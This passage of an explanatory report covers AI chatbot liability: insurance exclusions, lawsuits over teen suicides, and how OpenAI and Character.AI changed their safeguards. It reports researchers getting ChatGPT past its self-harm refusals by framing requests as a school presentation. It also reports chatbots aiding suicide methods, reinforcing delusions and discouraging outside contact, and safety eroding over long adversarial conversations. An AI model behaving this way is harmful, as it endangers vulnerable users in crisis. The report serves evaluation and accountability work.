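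The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional AI exclusions in January 2026. Its broadest form for general liability policies removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) is a narrower form that removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. A third form applies to separate policies covering products and completed work.

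The broad form would probably leave the shop without coverage for the bookcase injury, even if it had bought the best checker available. The words "arising out of" could also lead to disputes. If someone at the shop had uploaded the wrong assembly instructions and the chatbot had repeated them accurately, the insurer could blame the AI while the shop blamed the document. The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

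Lyons gives a good reason for insurers' caution: an AI system can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. An insurer can normally rely on most of its customers not having an accident in the same week. But if thousands of shops rent the same model, one faulty update could produce claims from all of them.

It is unclear how many deployers have lost cover. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. Five large insurers, including Chubb and AIG, had filed to use exclusions by April. But a filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion and doesn't show how many customers have it in their policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found in September that most insurers were still silent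 on AI. The law firm Lathrop GPM argues in *The AI Coverage Gap* that the rush to add exclusions suggests policies without them may cover AI claims.

Other policies may help with some losses. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) lists cyber, directors', and errors-and-omissions insurance, the last of which covers mistakes in professional or technology services. But *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) reports that insurers are adding AI exclusions to cyber and errors-and-omissions policies too.

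### Specialist cover and its audits

The gap has created a market for specialist AI insurance. Big "I", an association of insurance agents, described a policy from the start-up Testudo shortly before its planned launch at the end of 2025. The policy would cover injuries, defamation and financial losses caused by AI outputs, so it could pay for losses from both the fallen bookcase and a false returns policy. Testudo aimed it at businesses that use other companies' models and did not plan to insure developers or firms that customise models.

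Testudo promised not to require "invasive, time-consuming audits". It offered reports on a client's exposure to AI liability and monitoring of AI lawsuits, neither of which shows how often the client's chatbot is wrong. Skipping audits makes commercial sense, because if an expert audit of the shop's chatbot cost $20,000, it would exceed the $13,000 premium in the example.

Some insurers, including Munich Re and Armilla, assess how well an AI system performs before covering it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links its insurance to audits against a standard that it helped to write. Such an audit gives a deployer a reason to improve its safeguards if failing means paying more or losing cover. However, no insurer appears to have published premiums showing how much a deployer saves by adding a particular safeguard, so it is hard to know whether audits affect the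 price of a policy or only who can buy one.

### Inspector or cushion

Insurance has improved safety before. In the 1980s, American anaesthetists studied insurers' files on old malpractice claims and found that many deaths and brain injuries followed breathing problems that nobody had noticed in time. The profession adopted better monitoring, and some insurers charged lower premiums to doctors who used it. Individual hospitals had seen too few of these accidents to recognise the pattern. Similarly, an insurer with claims from thousands of chatbot deployers could find patterns that no single deployer would see, without needing the developer's data.

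There is also evidence that insurance makes people less careful. In a 2004 study comparing American states, the economists Cohen and Dehejia found that laws requiring drivers to buy insurance led to more traffic deaths. Drivers' premiums rise after accidents, but this evidently didn't remove the problem. Insurers would have even fewer past claims on which to base premiums for a shop whose chatbot might injure one customer in a century.

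For now, chatbot insurance looks closer to the drivers' case, because insurers have few claims to study and some sell cover without testing the chatbot. An exclusion gives a shop that can pay damages a strong reason to prevent injuries. If the shop can't pay, the exclusion is worse for the shopper, who may recover only $200,000 of her $1 million. Compulsory insurance would protect her better, but it would probably make the shop less careful unless the insurer inspected the chatbot or priced the risk accurately.

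Even a diligent insurer has a reason to favour some safeguards that don't prevent harm, because it pays only for successful claims. It could offer a discount for a disclaimer like the one in the earlier budget example, even if falling bookcases injured just as many people.

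## What companies changed after being sued, and how well it works

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) the same day, and most of the safeguards it lists were already running. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions. ChatGPT referred suicidal users to a crisis line, and a classifier blocked replies that broke the safety rules. A small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt someone else. OpenAI had introduced reminders to take a break a few weeks before the lawsuit, in a post conceding that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

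The new parts were an admission that the safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and a list of plans. OpenAI planned to build parental controls, let users reach emergency services with one click, and look for ways to involve someone the user trusts. It also planned to teach the model to recognise other dangerous states, such as feeling invincible after two nights without sleep. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) previewed the next 120 days of work and said the company had begun building family features earlier that year, before the suit.

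### The changes in order

eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that Character.AI introduced safety changes on the day in October 2024 when Megan Garcia sued over her son's death. They included a pop-up with a crisis line, which appeared when the software detected words about suicide, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The company then gave teenagers a separate language model, which it described to CBS News as "more conservative". A year after the first suit, it banned everyone under 18 from open-ended chat, with a two-hour daily limit until the ban took effect, as Fortune (2025) reported.

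| Date | Change | Lawsuits at the time | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI: crisis pop-up, stricter filtering for minors | Garcia sued the same day | News coverage of the death |
| December 2024 | Character.AI: separate model for teenagers | Families in Texas had just sued | Investigation by Texas's attorney general |
| August 2025 | OpenAI: break reminders | The Raines had not yet sued | Reports of delusion and dependence |
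| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI: parental controls and alerts | Raine, five weeks earlier | Hearing in Congress, federal inquiry, two attorneys general |
| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI: model retrained to handle distress | Raine | The same |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI: no open-ended chat for under-18s | *Garcia* had survived a motion to dismiss | Regulators' questions, SB 243, a federal bill to ban companions for minors |
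| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI: age prediction | Several deaths in litigation | SB 243 in force, plans for adult content |
| 7 May 2026 | OpenAI: Trusted Contact, an alert to a person the user chooses | Coordinated cases in California | Tumbler Ridge shooting |
| 14 May 2026 | OpenAI: safety notes carried from one chat to another | Joshi sued on 10 May | Tumbler Ridge shooting |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: ChatGPT for Teens | Florida had sued in June | Meta's settlement with the states |

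### What deployers did

Companies that use a chatbot for customer service have mostly switched it off or corrected a single answer. Air Canada had noted its chatbot's error a year before it lost to Jake Moffatt. Shortly after the ruling, an Ars Technica reporter could not find the chatbot on the airline's website. Air Canada may have withdrawn it because of the C$812 it was ordered to pay, because of worldwide ridicule, or for an unrelated reason.

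Aesthetify, the German clinic company, corrected its chatbot after a warning letter, before anyone sued. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa in 2023 in response to reports that it had advised people recovering from eating disorders to cut calories. Salmani and Lewis (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that Tessa followed fixed rules rather than generating its replies.

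A deployer can act this quickly because the chatbot is usually a convenience. OpenAI can't answer a lawsuit by withdrawing ChatGPT.

### Why the dates don't show the cause

Character.AI probably did not build its crisis pop-up in the hours after Garcia sued. It may have planned the feature anyway, or it may have expected the lawsuit, since her son had died eight months earlier. If it expected the lawsuit, liability caused a change before anyone sued. It is also easy to wrongly credit a lawsuit with a change that was already under way. OpenAI announced its safety notes four days after Vandana Joshi sued over the Florida State University shooting, but by then it had run more than 4,000 evaluations of them.

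The companies' own explanations don't establish whether the lawsuits caused the changes. Character.AI attributed its ban on teenage chat to "recent news reports" and questions from regulators, in a statement quoted by Movieguide. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI discusses its lawsuits under a separate heading and promises to improve the technology "independent of any litigation". A company with cases pending would probably write that whether or not it was true, because linking a safety change to a lawsuit can sound like an admission of fault.

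Several other pressures peaked in September 2025. Bereaved parents testified in Congress (O'Brien, 2025, *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to 'suicide coach'*), and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into seven chatbot providers. OpenAI published *Building towards age prediction* (2025) the same week as the hearing. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says that the company consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both were then reviewing its restructuring plan, so OpenAI had a reason to satisfy them that was unrelated to damages. Age prediction also had a commercial use. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to allow adult content, so it would need to know which users were adults.

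A better test would compare companies that faced different legal risks, as Galasso and Luo did with patents for different kinds of medical device. Suppose a chatbot fails 30% of crisis tests before its developer is sued and 15% a year later. Over the same year, similar chatbots whose developers nobody has sued go from 30% to 20%. The estimated effect of the lawsuit is

(15 − 30) − (20 − 30) = −5 percentage points

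and the other 10 points would probably have come anyway. Even this estimate could be too low, because developers who haven't been sued read the news and may improve out of fear.

Researchers could also compare topics within one company. If liability drives the work, a chatbot should improve most on the harms in the lawsuits. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) allows a crude version of this comparison. It gives the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards on difficult test conversations, before and after the October 2025 update. The share rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. Suicide and self-harm, the topic at the centre of *Raine*, improved least, although it also had the least room to improve. These figures don't fit the idea that OpenAI fixed only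 what it was sued over. OpenAI had worked on suicide for years, and publicity about delusional users could explain the gains on the other topics.

Regulators can also get companies to change without a family suing. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that the companion apps Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to crisis support when they detected self-harm in a message. Chai has since restricted free access to its companions, and Nomi has promised further age checks.

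### Crisis responses

Shortly before the Raines sued, researchers at the Centre for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) posed as teenagers while talking to ChatGPT. CCDH's *Fake Friend* (2025) reports that within minutes ChatGPT gave them instructions related to self-harm, and sometimes wrote goodbye letters. According to Education Week (2025), ChatGPT did recommend crisis lines, but the researchers got past its refusals by saying the information was for a presentation.

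After its October update, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards on suicide and self-harm had dropped by 65% in real traffic, but it didn't publish the starting rate. It also asked clinicians to compare the new model with GPT-4o in difficult conversations, and they found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so even a perfect score would depend partly on whose judgment OpenAI used. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that share still held when ChatGPT passed 900 million weekly users, about 1.35 million people a week would show such signs.

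Outside tests disagree on whether newer models are safer. CCDH sent the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-4o and GPT-5. Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, reports that GPT-5 was more likely to give harmful answers and to continue risky conversations. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, found that newer versions behaved better than older ones from the same developer, except for xAI's Grok. They had a language model play users with conditions such as depression or psychosis in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and another model scored the replies.

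CCDH counted harmful information, while Weilnhammer and colleagues looked more broadly at replies that reinforce an illness, for instance by agreeing with a delusion. A developer could therefore improve on one test and do worse on the other. The automated scores agreed only moderately with those of 27 clinicians, though the clinicians agreed with one another even less.

The most recent comparison suggests that the main problem now comes after the chatbot's first reply. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbot recommended help in its first reply in 99.7% of conversations. After that, the chatbots differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 almost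 always stopped recommending outside help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. In each of the five product lines with two versions to compare, the newer version stopped sooner. In both of OpenAI's lines, it continued through about half as many refusals as the older version.

A chatbot can stop repeating a referral and still check on the user. The Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral but rarely asked about safety once the user had changed the subject. Almost no chatbot asked why the user didn't want help, a question volunteers learn to ask in suicide-prevention training. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. SB 243's yearly count of referrals would make Gemini look best, although repeating a referral hasn't been shown to help.

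The 99.7% figure is hard to reconcile with the Common Sense Media tests, in which ChatGPT's teen version usually failed to name a hotline. The most likely explanation is wording. The simulated users in Nepal's study made plain statements such as "I have thought about killing myself", whereas a clinician can see a need for help in a much vaguer message. Nepal's team also tested the models directly, without the consumer apps' instructions and filters. If wording is the reason, chatbots do best on the phrases that a regulator or jury would try first.

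### Long conversations

OpenAI said in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long, difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) claimed a further 50% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm in long conversations. A score above 95% can't rise by half, so the second test must have been much harder or measured something else. Without the scenarios and the starting scores, outsiders can't tell how often the safeguards still fail.

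The best independent evidence comes from Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with the public versions of six products between May and July 2026. A language model played six people, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. Another model flagged harmful behaviour in the products' replies, such as helping with a suicide method or discouraging contact with other people.

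| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85% to 93% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% |
| Replika | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% |

GPT-5.5 did better when the user was planning suicide than when the user was only thinking about it, while Character.AI's characters became worse at recognising the danger as it grew more explicit. The companion apps rarely referred users to crisis help, though the test might not have counted pop-ups outside the chat. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which could have favoured GPT-5.5, but it scored Anthropic's Claude higher.

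In these results, safety was also only loosely related to litigation. Character.AI had faced lawsuits for longer than OpenAI but was still among the worst performers. Anthropic, which is not a defendant in the coordinated Californian cases, did best. The products differ too much for one round of tests to isolate the effect of being sued, but the results give little support to the idea that lawsuits alone make a chatbot safe.

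Twenty turns is short compared with the months of daily use that the families describe. Salmani and Lewis tested longer conversations with three small models that anyone can download. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for dangerous medical advice or help with weapons. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies. These percentages don't apply to a grieving teenager using ChatGPT, because the models lacked ChatGPT's extra filters and the simulated user was trying to get unsafe answers. But they do show that a safe first reply is weak evidence that replies will still be safe fifty turns later.

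### Age checks and parental controls

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) provides a baseline for age checks from 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity in December 2025 and January 2026, around the time OpenAI launched age prediction. When the supposed user stated an age or school grade, the chatbots estimated the age correctly 93% to 99% of the time. None of the chatbots blocked a child or sent one to a parent, although the companies' policies bar children under 13 or require a parent's consent.

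Fowler's testers later got much the same result from ChatGPT's own age prediction. One reason may be that OpenAI bases its estimate partly on how long an account has existed, when its owner is active and how its use changes over time. Test accounts have little history, and the same is true of accounts that children have just opened.

Character.AI's ban depends on the same kind of check. Before the ban took full effect, Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users only typed in a date of birth, which they could easily fake. The company promised a new system for checking ages, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how it would work. Months after the ban, Liao and colleagues held long conversations with Character.AI's characters using teenage personas, but they were not testing the age check,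 and an account registered to an adult would have passed it.

OpenAI's parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Linking automatically reduces sexual, violent and other sensitive content, and lets the parent set quiet hours or turn off memory. If the software detects signs of self-harm, trained staff review the conversation and may alert the parent. The teenager can unlink the account at any time, but OpenAI notifies the parent. OpenAI has reported "encouraging engagement from families" without saying how many have linked accounts.

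Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, say that most families don't understand or adopt parental controls. Their organisation, Common Sense Media, rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall after the first controls appeared. They also want to know how long alerts take and how many never arrive. The main outside evidence is CCDH's finding that alerts were inconsistent. BrightCanary's *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* also criticises the alerts, but the company sells a rival product and tested only one fake account.

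Reporting forms can fail as well. In September 2025, CCDH's researchers posed as a 13-year-old in Dublin and reported harmful replies through the form that OpenAI offers to comply with EU law. OpenAI did not respond to 19 out of 20 reports (CCDH, *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*).

### Judging the changes

| Change | On by default? | Covers harms outside the lawsuits? | Holds up in long conversations? | Measured by outsiders? |
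|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's retraining for distress | Yes | Yes, including mania | Better than most rivals over 20 turns | Yes, with mixed results |
| Notes carried between chats | Yes | Suicide, self-harm and violence only | Only OpenAI has reported results | No published test |
| Parental controls | No | Yes, including eating disorders since 2026 | Quiet hours help; alerts are unproven | A few tests, mostly poor |
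| Age prediction | Yes | For minors only | Should improve with use, but unproven | Yes, with poor results |
| Trusted Contact | No | Suicide and self-harm only | Unknown | No published test |
| Character.AI's ban for minors | Yes | Yes, but not for adults | Ends them if the age check works | Not the age check; the adult chat did badly |
| Deployers' corrections | Yes | Usually one wrong answer | Rarely relevant | Seldom |

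OpenAI's retraining is the best of these changes because it reaches adults, needs no sign-up and covers several kinds of distress, but it is harder to show to a jury than parental controls or Trusted Contact. Those two features help only people who enrolled before the crisis. Character.AI made the most drastic change by limiting its chatbot to adults, but the chatbot is still dangerous for them.

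### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI now moves some sensitive conversations to a slower model that reasons before it answers. Paying customers complained about being switched to a model they thought inferior, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today*. One said that when he told ChatGPT a storm had knocked over his plant, it replied, "Just breathe. It's going to be okay." Each mistake like this is trivial, but people who see enough of them learn to ignore such messages even when they matter.

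The privacy drawbacks are larger. ChatGPT can now keep a note about a user's suicidal thoughts and use it in a later conversation. OpenAI says it keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its own evaluations, the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some are presumably wrong. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Five weeks later, it was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager if it couldn't reach the parents.

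Trusted Contact is more carefully balanced. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a person reviews each case, ideally within an hour, before the chosen friend or relative receives a short message with no transcript. This may leave a worried friend with too little information, but an adult who controls the arrangement has less reason to avoid the subject with ChatGPT.

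Withdrawing a service can hurt the people a safeguard is meant to protect. Character.AI replaced teenagers' open-ended chat with interactive fiction, as described in TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. A lonely fifteen-year-old may move to another companion app instead, and eSafety found that some of those offer little crisis support. Tessa's users had even fewer alternatives, because the charity was closing its staffed helpline at about the same time.

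### Safeguards ordered by a court

Google and Character.AI did not publish a list of new safeguards when they agreed to settle *Garcia* and related suits in January 2026. Character.AI had already closed open-ended chat to minors, so the settlement may have changed nothing in the product. In private settlements, the family often receives money and the company avoids a verdict, without the public learning whether the company promised any technical changes.

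In their complaint, the Raines ask the court to order more safeguards: mandatory age verification, parental consent, alerts to parents, and a block on suicide-method requests that users can't get around. The order would also require ChatGPT to end any conversation about self-harm or suicide methods and OpenAI to undergo quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI has since introduced softer versions of several of these. It predicts ages instead of verifying them, and it alerts parents only if the family has linked accounts. It has not adopted automatic termination or quarterly audits. There are good clinical reasons not to end these conversations automatically, but the reasons for not adopting the audits are less obvious.

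Florida and Texas also want outside checks. The German orders against Aesthetify and Google are easy to enforce, because anyone can repeat the question and see whether the forbidden statement appears again. Checking compliance with an order to handle suicidal users safely is harder, because it requires thousands of test conversations and an agreed way to score them.

An outside assessment can miss serious problems. Facebook's 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years. Facebook paid the accounting firm PwC to do this, and PwC found the privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. A monitor for ChatGPT could make the same mistake if it only confirmed that OpenAI had a crisis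 policy and a review team. It would need to choose its own test conversations, run them on the public app, and publish how many failed.
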